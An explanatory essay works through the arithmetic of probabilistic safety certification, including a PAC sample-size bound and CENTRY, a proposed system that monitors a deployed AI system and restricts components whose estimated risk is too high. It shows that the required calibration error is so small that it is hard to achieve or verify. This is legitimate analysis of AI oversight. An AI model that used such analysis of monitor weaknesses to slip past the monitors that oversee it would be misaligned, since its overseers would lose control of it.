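A small tolerance for violations costs much more data than a small δ. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a sample size that is enough to certify, with confidence 1 − δ, that a system violates a one-step safety condition with probability at most α:

N ≥ (5/α) · ( ln(4/δ) + d · ln(40/α) ).

The number d measures how rich the family of candidate certificates is. For d = 10 and α = δ = 0.01, N is about 44,500. Making δ ten times smaller raises N by 2.6%, while making α ten times smaller raises it more than twelvefold. Dividing a tolerance among more properties or steps makes each α smaller.

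*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a tolerance very finely. It proposes a system that monitors a deployed AI system from its observable behaviour, estimates how much risk comes from the training data, the hardware and the model, and restricts any component whose estimated risk is too high. Each component has a limit, and the aim is to keep all three below their limits for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − Λ.

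CENTRY forecasts the probability that component j exceeds its limit at step k. Suppose the true probability is never more than c above the forecast, where c is the calibration error. If the component's share of the total tolerance Λ at that step is ε_jk, the system must keep the forecast at or below ε_jk − c, so that the true probability is at most ε_jk. The shares add up to at most Λ, so by the union bound the probability that any component exceeds its limit at any step is also at most Λ.

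With an even split, each share is Λ/(3T). A tolerance of 0.03 over three components and 100 steps gives each of the 300 component-step pairs a share of 0.0001, so the calibration error c must be smaller than that. If c = 0.00005, the error uses half of each share, and forecasts may not exceed the remaining 0.00005. If c = 0.001, no forecast is low enough, because the error alone is larger than the share.

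Dividing the budget unevenly doesn't help, because every share must still be at least c. With 300 shares and a budget of 0.03, c can't exceed 0.0001. An error that small is also hard to check. To show with 99% confidence that an event has a probability below 0.0001, a designer needs about 46,000 independent trials in which it never happens.

A designer can relax the requirement by forecasting fewer events. CENTRY assumes that component risks change slowly, so the sum over steps will often count one long excess many times. If the system instead forecast the probability that a component exceeds its limit at any time in the next 100 steps, the risk budget would be split into three shares of 0.01, and the allowed calibration error could be up to a hundred times larger. The paper does not include this variant, and forecasts over 100 steps may be less accurate.

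Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY in experiments, and they state that the calibration must be established separately for each deployment. Until then, the bound shows how accurate the forecasts must be but gives no evidence that any monitor reaches that accuracy.
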